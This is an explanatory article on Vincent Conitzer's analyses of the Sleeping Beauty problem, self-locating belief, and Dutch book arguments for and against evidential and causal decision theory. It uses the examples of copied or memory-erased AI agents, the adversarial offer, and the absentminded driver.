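# Vincent Conitzer on self-locating belief and identity for AI agents that can be copied

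## Sleeping Beauty and belief about where one is

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses an illustration from the literature in which a person has a perfect map but doesn't know where on it to put the "you are here" arrow. Philosophers have argued about such beliefs for decades, mostly with invented examples, but software makes the examples real. An operator can erase a program's memory or run several copies of it, and the program may then know everything relevant about its surroundings except which copy it is, or whether it has faced the same decision before.

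Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where he leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). He works mainly on the overlap of AI and game theory. He has also worked at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI on how puzzles like Sleeping Beauty bear on the philosophy of mind.

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) gives a practical case. A car has an AI that takes over only in certain dangerous situations and keeps no record of having done so. Half of all cars have careful drivers, who will get into one such situation. The other half have careless drivers, who will get into two. The AI has just taken over and needs to decide how probable it is that the driver is careful. The answer may affect how the AI drives in the next few seconds. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) present a version in *Foundations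 of Cooperative AI* in which the answer may affect when the AI hands back control. They add that the manufacturer may have left out the record on purpose, to spare drivers embarrassment or higher insurance rates.

The AI knows how common each kind of driver is, but it cannot tell whether this is a careful driver's only emergency, a careless driver's first or a careless driver's second, because all three look the same to it.

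### The problem and its two answers

The car example is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought into philosophy in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. She knows these rules but can't tell the possible wakings apart. The question is what credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, she should have in Heads when she wakes. The car example replaces Heads with "careful", Tails with "careless" and waking with "intervention".

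Philosophers describe her situation with centered worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and moment marked ("I am here, now"). The Heads world has one center that fits Beauty's experience, and the Tails world has two. Conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for changing one's beliefs, works for fixed facts such as the atomic number of lead, because whatever a person has learned for certain stays certain. It works poorly for beliefs about which center one occupies. Someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon has to give up that certainty half an hour later, and the rule has no step for doing so. Beauty therefore has no standard procedure to apply.

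Halfers answer 1/2. On Sunday Beauty's credence in Heads was 1/2, since the coin is fair. She already knew that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking gives her no new information about the coin and no reason to change her credence.

Thirders answer 1/3, and their simplest argument is about long-run frequency. Suppose there are 100 cars. The 50 careful drivers cause 50 interventions and the 50 careless drivers cause 100, so one third of the 150 interventions happen with a careful driver at the wheel. An AI that answered "1/3" at every intervention would match that frequency. Halfers can accept this count and reply that half of the *cars* have careful drivers. The disagreement is then about whether the AI should treat its case as a typical car or a typical intervention, which frequencies alone do not decide.

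Elga has another argument for 1/3, which does not depend on repeating the experiment. Suppose Beauty, on waking, learned that the coin had landed Tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world would hold whichever day it was, so she should think them equally likely. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they need the result only to decide what to do on Tuesday, and her credence that a fair coin will land Heads on a future toss should be 1/2. So Heads-Monday is as likely as Tails-Monday, which is as likely as Tails-Tuesday, and each has probability 1/3. A halfer must reject some step of this argument, and halfers disagree about which.

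### Copies instead of forgetting

Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the problem to agents that are in the same epistemic state at different times or places, meaning that what they know, including about themselves, is the same. Erasing an agent's memory produces this state at two times and copying the agent produces it in two places, so the problem doesn't depend on sleep or on there being only one Beauty. Two of their examples use the same numbers as Sleeping Beauty, with an equal chance of one instance or two. In the first, half of all households install an AI system on one device and the other half install it on two, and each installation has to judge how likely it is to be the only one in the house. In the second, an opponent may, with probability 1/2, first run a simulation of the agent to see what it will do, and the agent has to judge how likely it is that no simulation ever takes place.

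Game theorists model all of these cases with the information set, a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore treat a copied agent as forgetful, because one copy does not know what another copy just knew. They say an agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew, including its own earlier choices. They also point out that developers have reasons to want imperfect recall, including privacy and testing. An agent that developers first test in simulation must later act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about everyone it turned down.

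Beauty goes through both of her Tails wakings, whereas no single installation runs on both devices, so one may object that a copy is somebody else. But this difference gives neither installation any evidence that a forgetful agent would lack, and it is hard to see what else a credence should respond to. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* supports this reply by arguing that a man who learns that someone has duplicated him should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original. Still, Conitzer and Oesterheld say only that one can argue for the equivalence of copying and forgetting. Some thirders would like to avoid it, because their reasoning would make Beauty nearly certain of Tails if the Tails world contained enough duplicates.

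### The Reflection Principle

Halfers have long had a second argument, based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under this principle, a person who is certain that she will have a particular credence tomorrow, and who expects no new information or mental mishap in between, should have that credence today. Thirders seem to violate it, because a thirder's credence in Heads is 1/2 on Sunday even though she knows it will be 1/3 on Monday.

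Elga accepts the clash and concludes that the principle has exceptions. What day it is has no bearing on Beauty's credence in Heads on Sunday, but it does when she wakes. Her credence is then 1/2 if she assumes it is Monday and 0 if she assumes it is Tuesday, and her overall credence must be a weighted average of the two. A thirder gives Monday a credence of 2/3, so the credence in Heads is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

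Conitzer (2015) offers a different defense in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. He doubts that the thirder breaks any version of the principle worth keeping. The objection considers only Beauty's credence on Monday, but she cannot tell which day it is when she wakes. If the coin lands Heads, she sleeps through Tuesday, and if she could somehow notice in her sleep that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of Heads. Her credence in Heads on Monday is 1/3. Including that certainty, her credence on Tuesday is 1 after Heads and 1/3 after Tails, which averages 2/3. The average over the two days is therefore 1/2, the credence she started with.

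### The Halfer Rule and the two coins

An AI designer needs a method that applies beyond this one puzzle. The most natural way to generalize the answer 1/2 is what the philosopher Briggs named the Halfer Rule. Under this rule, Beauty eliminates every possible world that her evidence excludes, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they add up to 1, keeping their proportions. In the original problem, waking excludes neither world, so the probability of Heads stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 if the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday.

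That last result looks like a strength. The philosopher David Lewis, also a halfer, split the Tails half equally between the two days, 1/4 each. Learning that it is Monday then removes 1/4 and raises Heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, for a coin that the researchers may not have tossed yet. Beauty could foresee this shift on Sunday, and it exposes her to a Dutch book, a set of bets she accepts one by one that together guarantee a loss. The Halfer Rule avoids both the shift and this Dutch book, and it seems to satisfy Reflection.

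Conitzer shows that it does not, using an example in which the researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coins land, and she forgets Monday's waking as before. On Monday they show her coin one and on Tuesday coin two. The coins look alike, so seeing one does not tell her the day.

| | HH (1/4) | HT (1/4) | TH (1/4) | TT (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
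| Monday | sees Heads | sees Heads | sees Tails | sees Tails |
| Tuesday | sees Heads | sees Tails | sees Heads | sees Tails |

Beauty wakes and sees Heads. How confident should she be that the two coins match? Surely 1/2. The other coin is fair, and today's coin has no bearing on it. (With biased coins things would be different. If each had a 2/3 chance of Heads, seeing Tails would rightly lower her credence in a match from 5/9 to 1/3.)

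Under the Halfer Rule, if Beauty sees Heads, she excludes only TT. The other three worlds were equally likely at the start, so each gets 1/3. The coins match in only one of them, HH, so her credence in a match is 1/3. If she sees Tails, the same steps exclude HH, and her credence is again 1/3. So on Sunday her credence in a match is 1/2, even though she knows it will be 1/3 on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coins land. The thirder could explain such a shift by pointing to a day that Beauty sleeps through, but in this example she is awake on both days.

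The problem gets worse if the researchers tell her the day a few minutes after she has seen the coin. Suppose she saw Heads and now hears that it is Monday. Only HH and HT remain possible, so her credence in a match rises to 1/2. Hearing "Tuesday" would have the same effect. She knows in advance that either answer will move her to 1/2, yet her credence stays at 1/3 until she hears one. Conitzer calls this perhaps the most egregious violation of Reflection in the debate, and it is hard to disagree. In the known cases where a rational person can foresee such a change of mind, the person is about to lose information, but Beauty stays awake, takes no drug in the meantime, and loses none.

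The rule goes wrong because it keeps only what the evidence implies about the world as a whole. "Today's coin shows Heads" implies only that at least one coin landed Heads, and someone who had learned just that should assign a match probability 1/3. But Beauty has also learned which way today's coin landed, and the rule discards this self-locating information. Thirders avoid the mistake. Of the four wakings on which Beauty sees Heads, two are in HH, one is in HT and one is in TH, so their credence in a match is 1/2.

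### A way out for halfers, and what it costs

A halfer can drop the rule and keep the number. Conitzer suggests that Beauty treat her present waking as a random draw from the wakings she actually has. In HH every draw shows Heads. In HT and TH a draw shows Heads half the time, and in TT never. By Bayes' rule,

P(HH | sees Heads) = (1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

This is the right answer, and the original problem still gives 1/2, because there every draw in either world yields the same experience.

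The problem appears when the researchers let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed Tails. In HT and TH she now wakes only once, and is certain to see Heads. All three likelihoods are 1, so her credence in HH falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Her evidence on waking is still a coin showing Heads. The only change is to the Tails days, which she could have told apart from this one. A halfer cannot easily reject 1/3 in this variant. The evidence excludes TT, symmetry makes HT and TH equal, and the only reason to favor HH is that it contains more wakings, which is a thirder's reason. A halfer who insists that the Tails days cannot matter must therefore also give the disastrous answer of 1/3 in the first version, whereas thirders say 1/2 in both.

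Some dependence on procedure is ordinary. If a friend tosses two coins and uncovers one at random, and it shows Heads, the chance that the coins match is 1/2. If the friend always uncovers a Heads when there is one, the chance is 1/3. But the friend actually selects a coin, whereas Beauty experiences all her wakings and nobody selects one. The dependence would also be awkward in an engineered system, because it seems wrong that a parking feature should change what a car's AI believes about the driver in an emergency. Suppose the AI also wakes for ten routine parking maneuvers per driver, again without records. Emergencies then make up one of 11 wakings with a careful driver and two of 12 with a careless one. On the random-draw method, the AI's credence in "careful" during an emergency drops from 1/2 to 6/17, about 0.35. With more parking, it approaches the thirder's 1/3.

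Another difficulty is that, in a scenario the philosopher John Pittard devised, the random-draw method leads two participants with the same information to different credences. Conitzer notes that an outsider could profit by betting against both. He leaves open the possibility that some other form of halfing has acceptable consequences. His example refutes the Halfer Rule but not the answer of 1/2 in the original problem, though that answer loses the simple rule that made it attractive.

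### Two ways to decide

Conitzer raises the possibility that, for practical purposes, it does not matter which of the competing theories of self-locating belief an AI system uses, as long as the designer combines it with the right decision theory. The two main candidates for that decision theory lead to different choices when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The two players run the same program on the same inputs, but neither can influence the other.

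Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent can't influence its copy's choice, so the probability *p* that the copy cooperates is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating has an expected value of 3*p*. Defecting has an expected value of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is higher by 1 for any *p*. The agent and its copy therefore both defect, and each gets 1.

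Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, treating the act itself as evidence. Cooperating is conclusive evidence that the agent's copy also cooperates, which gives a payoff of 3. If the agent defects, the copy defects too and the payoff is 1, so the agent cooperates. The copy need not be exact. In his talk slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer asks about a twin who almost always makes the same choice. If the two agree with probability *q* whichever act the agent picks, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting 4 − 3*q*, so with these payoffs EDT favors cooperation whenever *q* is above 2/3.

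Humans rarely meet anyone so similar to themselves, but different people may well run copies of the same software agent to act for them. A forgetful agent is in much the same position with itself. If the coin landed Tails, Beauty's decision on this waking is very good evidence of her decision on the other, but she cannot influence that other decision now, just as a player cannot influence its copy.

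## Betting arguments against evidential and causal decision theory

Halfers and thirders have tried to settle their dispute by asking which of them would lose money. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised the best-known Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday a bookie sells Beauty a ticket that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands Tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another ticket, which costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed Heads. A halfer thinks both prices are fair, so a tiny discount would make her want to buy. If she buys at these prices, she loses 5 however the coin lands. If it lands Heads, she spends 25 and collects 20. If it lands Tails, she buys the waking ticket twice, so she spends 35 and collects 30.

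A sure loss proves little if the bookie exploits something that Beauty doesn't know. Hitchcock illustrated this with a Dutch book against thirders. On Sunday the bookie sells a thirder a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on Heads, and on Monday a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on Tails. She loses 5 whatever happens, but only because he doesn't sell her another Tails ticket on Tuesday. If he did, she would end up 5 ahead after Tails. If she knew that he sold the Tails ticket only on Mondays, she could infer from his offer that it was Monday. Her credence in Tails would then fall to 1/2, and she would refuse.

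The Dutch book against halfers needs no such advantage, because the bookie can go through the experiment with Beauty, sleeping and forgetting whenever she does. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, considers this perhaps the strongest sign that such a loss reveals some irrationality. Beauty can know the bookie's entire plan and still accept the bets that guarantee her loss.

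### Counting the wakings once

Hitchcock's argument assumes that a halfer bets at even odds, but a halfer who follows EDT does not. She reasons that if she buys the waking ticket and the coin landed Tails, she also buys it on the other day. She would then lose 20 in total on Tails and win only 10 on Heads. Her expected value is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5, so she refuses the ticket. Kai Draper and Joel Pust made this reply, building on work by Frank Arntzenius.

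In 2010 Briggs proved a more general result: thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books. Both accept a bet exactly when

Σ Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0.

The sum runs over the possible worlds W. Cr(W) is the halfer's credence in a world, N(W) is the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X(W) is what a single bet earns there. A thirder who follows CDT includes N(W) in her credence, giving more weight to worlds with more wakings, and considers only the current bet. A halfer who follows EDT includes N(W) in the payoff instead, because she expects to bet the same way each time she wakes.

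An agent can be led into a sure loss if she counts the wakings in neither her credences nor her expected payoffs, or if she counts them in both. Briggs built a Dutch book against a thirder who follows EDT and so counts them in both. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails, and at each waking she takes one that loses 20 on Heads and wins 5 on Tails. She too loses 5 either way. The table shows the expected value that each kind of agent assigns to the waking bet in the two books. If that value is 0, a small discount is enough to make the agent accept.

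| | Hitchcock's waking bet (Heads +10, Tails −10) | Briggs's waking bet (Heads −20, Tails +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 0 | −7.5 |
| Halfer with EDT | −5 | −5 |
| Thirder with CDT | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Thirder with EDT | −10 | 0 |

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that the causal halfer's loss counts against her. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he compares her to someone playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. Beauty would prefer that both wakings refuse the bet, but she controls only one of them, and whatever the other does, she expects to do better by accepting. But a causal thirder also controls only one waking, and she avoids the loss. In Schwarz's version, the waking bet wins $60 on Heads and loses $40 on Tails. She values it at 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 40, or about −$6.67, and turns it down. So the loss seems to come from the halfer's credence more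 than from her lack of control.

Conitzer proves a similar result in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). When payoffs add up across wakings, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected total, but a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) derives the thirder's odds from a different goal, making Beauty's wealth grow as fast as possible. The number of wakings still matters because a bet that she makes twice multiplies her wealth twice.

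### A halfer who gives up causal decision theory

A halfer can also respond by dropping CDT. Zhang (2026) defends the answer 1/2 this way in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* and gives three reasons to think CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

One objection is that people normally apply CDT when the facts that matter already lie in the past, but if it is Monday, Beauty has not yet made Tuesday's decision, and both halfers and thirders think Monday is the more likely day. This seems beside the point, because CDT is concerned with what an act can influence. The drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, just as the passage of time prevents Tuesday's choice from influencing Monday's.

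Zhang also argues that a causal halfer who foresaw the loss would refuse to take part in the experiment, or would demand that it be stopped as soon as she heard of the waking bet. She would then lose nothing. But the example gives her neither option. And if she has to avoid a situation because she knows how her own rule will make her choose in it, that counts against the rule.

In the last objection, Beauty wakes 100 times after Tails. She would then probably not choose the same way every time, which suits CDT better than EDT, but a causal halfer who keeps accepting the bet loses far more than before. A causal thirder would have a credence of 1/101 in Heads and would refuse the bet every time, so the example counts against combining CDT with halfing, not against CDT itself.

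Zhang's position has the same weakness as David Lewis's, because on both views learning that it is Monday raises Beauty's credence in Heads to 2/3. Draper and Pust devised a Dutch book that exploits this shift. Suppose a bookie sells her a ticket on Sunday for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands Tails. Once the researchers have told her that it is Monday, he sells her another for 20 that pays 30 if it landed Heads. She spends 35 and collects 30 however the coin lands. EDT does not prevent the loss, because she wakes only once on Monday, so there is no other choice that hers could be evidence about. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against the same position without bets, by supposing that Beauty dreams. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 while she dreams and must drop below that when she learns that the researchers have woken her today.

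That leaves the halfer who follows EDT and whose credence stays at 1/2. Briggs's proof seems to protect this halfer, but it assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

### The White-Black-Grey case

Conitzer's example drops that assumption. The researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and as usual she forgets Monday's waking. Her only clue is the color of the room. A fair coin with a white side and a black side determines the color of Monday's room. A second fair coin determines Tuesday's. One side of it is grey and the other is marked "opposite", which means black if Monday's room was white and white if it was black.

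The bookie offers two kinds of ticket. The Grey ticket is on sale once, before the experiment. It costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands Grey. The Opposite ticket is on sale whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, but never in a grey one. It costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands Opposite.

| | White, Grey (1/4) | White, Opposite (1/4) | Black, Opposite (1/4) | Black, Grey (1/4) |
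|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Grey ticket | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Opposite ticket, Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Opposite ticket, Tuesday | not on sale | +9 | +9 | not on sale |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An agent who buys every ticket therefore loses 2 however the coins land. The Grey ticket is a good buy on any theory, since it costs 20 and its expected payout is 21. The argument therefore depends on whether she buys the Opposite ticket.

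Suppose she wakes in a white room. That excludes only the world Black, Grey. Each of the other three contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that she should give each a credence of 1/3. This agreement makes the example useful, because nothing that goes wrong can be blamed on a disputed credence. Her credence in Opposite is 2/3. Under CDT, the ticket's expected payout is 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than the price of 24, so she refuses.

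Under EDT, she also considers what her choice implies about her choice in the black room. The two rooms are alike in every way relevant to the bet, so if she buys in one, she very probably buys in the other. She gains 9 twice if the coin landed Opposite and loses 24 once if it landed Grey. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. The same reasoning leads her to buy in a black room, and the bookie makes his profit of 2.

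Before the experiment, she could have worked out that always buying the Opposite ticket is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. The policy looks better from inside the white room because of a selection effect. She also evaluates buying in black rooms, but her evidence has excluded the one world in which a black-room purchase loses money. In a black room, she likewise ignores the losing white-room purchase.

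Conitzer suggests that a causal thirder might trace the error to EDT, which counts the effect of an act several times in worlds with several similar wakings. Halfing makes a second mistake by giving those worlds too little credence. In most versions of Sleeping Beauty the two mistakes cancel, because the wakings at which she would choose alike are the same ones she can't tell apart. But she can tell white and black wakings apart even though she would choose alike in both, so halfing gives the correct credences and nothing offsets EDT's double counting.

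This argument assumes that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choices in a black one. Conitzer defends this premise with an analogy. If we see Kim treat a person on her left kindly, we become more confident that she would be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. We could imagine such a difference for Beauty, such as a brain scan showing that separate regions make her decisions in white and black rooms. But we could equally stipulate a scan showing that color has no influence on her decisions, and the Dutch book has to work in only one version of the story to count against EDT. The correlation can also be imperfect. With these stakes, EDT recommends buying the ticket as long as buying in one room raises the probability of buying in the other by more than 1/3.

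### Two Beauties and no forgetting

The example does not require amnesia. Conitzer replaces the single Beauty with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account and both want to maximize its balance. The researchers wake only White with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both at once, in separate rooms, with probability 1/2. Before the experiment, each twin buys half of a Grey ticket, which now pays if only one of them wakes. On waking, each can buy an Opposite ticket, which pays if both wake.

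White knows who she is and has forgotten nothing. By ordinary conditionalization, her credence that Black is also awake is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. If she follows EDT, she assumes that Black will choose as she does, and she again calculates an expected gain of 4. Both twins buy, and the account loses 2 in every case. Two instances of one program would be in this position if they shared a budget but ran on separate machines with no connection between them. This result is awkward for EDT because the same reasoning lets two copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

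Conitzer is cautious about calling this loss irrational. Philosophers have argued much less about what a Dutch book shows about two agents than about what it shows about one. Rational players also do badly together in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Conitzer answers that they want different things, whereas the twins want exactly the same thing. Although Schwarz defends CDT, he agrees on this point in *More troublesome sequential choices*, where he says that agents who care only about the total can't fall into a tragedy of the commons. To meet the possible objection that the bookie unfairly knows more than either twin, Conitzer uses two bookies with a joint account, one accompanying each twin.

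### Replies on behalf of evidential decision theory

Instead of denying the correlation, an evidentialist can avoid the loss by choosing a whole policy in advance. The ex ante optimal policy, the plan with the highest expected payoff before the experiment begins, is to buy the Grey ticket and refuse the Opposite one, for an expected gain of 1. But to follow this policy when she stands in a white room, Beauty has to give weight to the world Black, Grey, which she can see is not actual. She gives up judging acts by the evidence she now has, which was a large part of EDT's appeal.

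Caspar Oesterheld has suggested that an agent should identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with it. He proposed this for other reasons, but it can be applied to Conitzer's example. Suppose Beauty identifies with her white and black wakings but not with her grey ones, when she has nothing to decide. She applies the halfer's random-draw method only to the wakings she identifies with. In the world White, Grey the draw is certain to be white, and in each of the two Opposite worlds it is white half the time. These are the same likelihoods as in the two-coin example, so when she sees white her credence in Grey is 1/2.

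The Opposite ticket is now worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, the same as before the experiment, and she refuses it. This fix works only for halfers. A thirder who identified with the same group would still give Opposite a credence of 2/3, because the Opposite worlds contain twice as many members of that group, and she would still buy the ticket under EDT.

Conitzer anticipates this kind of move in a footnote about reference classes, the groups of observers or moments from which an agent regards itself as drawn. He finds it hard to justify leaving out the grey room without mentioning the bets on offer, and hard to accept that credences should depend on those bets. If the bookie started selling tickets in grey rooms too, Beauty's credence in Grey on seeing white would drop from 1/2 to 1/3, even though nothing about the coins or the rooms had changed. This is a strange result for anyone who wants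 credences to measure how likely something is, though it may not bother someone who thinks of them purely as tools for choosing.

Some evidentialists prefer to keep both EDT and ordinary updating and deny that Dutch books of this sort are decisive, as *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* does. Conitzer calls the argument a serious blow to EDT but concedes that it doesn't seem to apply when an act is evidence about something other than similar decisions, such as a brain lesion. He is unsure whether anyone can coherently restrict EDT to those cases.

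### The adversarial offer

CDT is not vulnerable in the White-Black-Grey case, but Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. If it succeeds, then it and Hitchcock's together show that CDT is vulnerable to a Dutch book with either of the two credences. Korzukhin attributes the problem to CDT letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision.

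Conitzer also helped build a case against CDT that involves neither copies nor forgetting. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

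Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability only 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he loses $0.25. A buyer who follows EDT therefore declines. A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents as fixed and asks how likely each box is to be full. At least one box must contain money, because the seller can't have predicted that he would take both. The two probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/2. Buying that box seems to gain him at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

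Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that turns the expected loss into a certain one. The day before the sale, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and he expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

This is worse for CDT than the older Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave another containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes and usually find only the $1,000, but they can reply that the million was never there for them to take. In the adversarial offer, however, any agent can walk away at no cost.

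A seller who is right only 55% of the time still profits with any prize between $2 and about $2.22. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but standard CDT never requires him to, and a seller who can see the toss could empty both boxes in response.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several repairs. A buyer who follows the policy that CDT would have chosen in advance declines to pay the $0.20, but he still buys a box in the simple version, which has only one decision. A more promising repair is to consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for that option. The buyer then buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

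In the main causalist reply, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer use the credences he had before he began to deliberate. Schwarz thinks the chosen option must look best at the moment of choice. As the buyer leans toward one box, he gains evidence that it is empty, and the other begins to look better. Taking neither is no more stable, since that would be evidence that both are full. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

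This may well be enough for a human buyer. But a deterministic program needs some rule to resolve its indecision, and a seller with a copy of the code can run that rule in advance. Schwarz accepts that no choice is then stable. He finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the matter, in which case paying $0.20 might make sense for an agent that knows it is inclined to buy. A designer who wants a program to buy nothing would have to add that instruction to CDT.

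## Choosing well under memory loss and simulation

A Dutch book argument treats lost money as a sign of bad credences or a bad decision theory. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes a game, Three Awakenings, in which Beauty does badly even though nobody would dispute her credences. The researchers don't toss a coin. They wake her on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, erase her memory each time, and have her press Left or Right. Her payment at the end depends only on how often she pressed Right.

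| Presses of Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

When she wakes, her credence in each day should be 1/3, but the day doesn't affect the payment. Suppose she assumes that her other two presses match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right today instead of Left raises the payment from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises the payment from $0 to $100. Under CDT she therefore presses Right. She reasons the same way on all three days and ends up with $100, although she would have earned $200 by always pressing Left.

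Conitzer then adds a biased coin. It lands Heads 99% of the time, in which case the game goes on as before. If it lands Tails, Beauty earns $100 for each press of Left. With the correct credence of 99% in Heads, she presses Right and earns $99 on average. If she somehow had the probabilities backwards, she would press Left and earn $201, even though her credence would be wrong.

These examples respond to an argument by the philosopher James Shaw. In his Waking Game, Beauty wakes once after Heads and four times after Tails, and her payment after Tails depends on the combination of buttons she pressed. A thirder who follows CDT always presses Right and gets $200, while always pressing Left would earn $250 on average. Shaw counted this against thirding. But the same kind of failure occurs in Three Awakenings, where no credence is disputed, so the problem may be coordinating with one's other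 wakings.

### Games in which payoffs add up

Conitzer removes the coordination problem by considering only additive games. In an additive game, Beauty's actions never change how often she wakes or what she knows each time, and each action has the same effect on the total payoff whatever she does at her other wakings. A series of ordinary bets is additive, but Three Awakenings is not, because pressing Right can gain her $100 or lose her $300, depending on the other two presses.

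Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her ex ante expected payoff in these games. When the payoffs are evaluated on Sunday, each waking is weighted by the probability of the coin toss outcome that leads to it. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the Heads waking and the two Tails wakings therefore have a weight of 1/2 each. The thirder's credences are 1/3 each, which are the same weights divided by 3/2. Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which act has the highest expected payoff. Because the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each waking, choosing the best act separately in each information set also maximizes the total.

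A halfer who follows CDT can choose badly because she gives each of the two Tails wakings a probability of only 1/4. Suppose Beauty earns 3 for pressing Left at a Heads waking and 2 for pressing Right at a Tails waking. The halfer values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × 2 = 1, so she presses Left. But before the experiment, the expected payoff is 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2 for always pressing Right and only 1.5 for always pressing Left. A thirder values Left at 1/3 × 3 = 1 and Right at 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, so she correctly presses Right.

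Conitzer does not think this settles the dispute. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs, even if that differs from what was best on Sunday. He also can't rule out that some other natural class of games favors halfers, though he doubts it would be as compelling. He considers a purer test, in which Beauty gets chocolate right after each choice and cares about nothing beyond the next few minutes. Her choices would then have to reflect her beliefs, but the example is so restricted that we might learn little more from it than from asking for her credence directly. The theorem is probably more useful to a software designer than to a philosopher, since a designer who wants a program to earn as much as possible over its whole run has already accepted the ex ante standard.

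### The absentminded driver

Many decisions are not additive, because what an agent does now affects which decisions it faces later. The standard example is the absentminded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and at each he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

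He would earn 4 if his memory worked. Because it doesn't, he can't plan to treat the exits differently. Always leaving gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, but he can do better by randomizing. If he leaves with probability *x* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *x* = 1/3.

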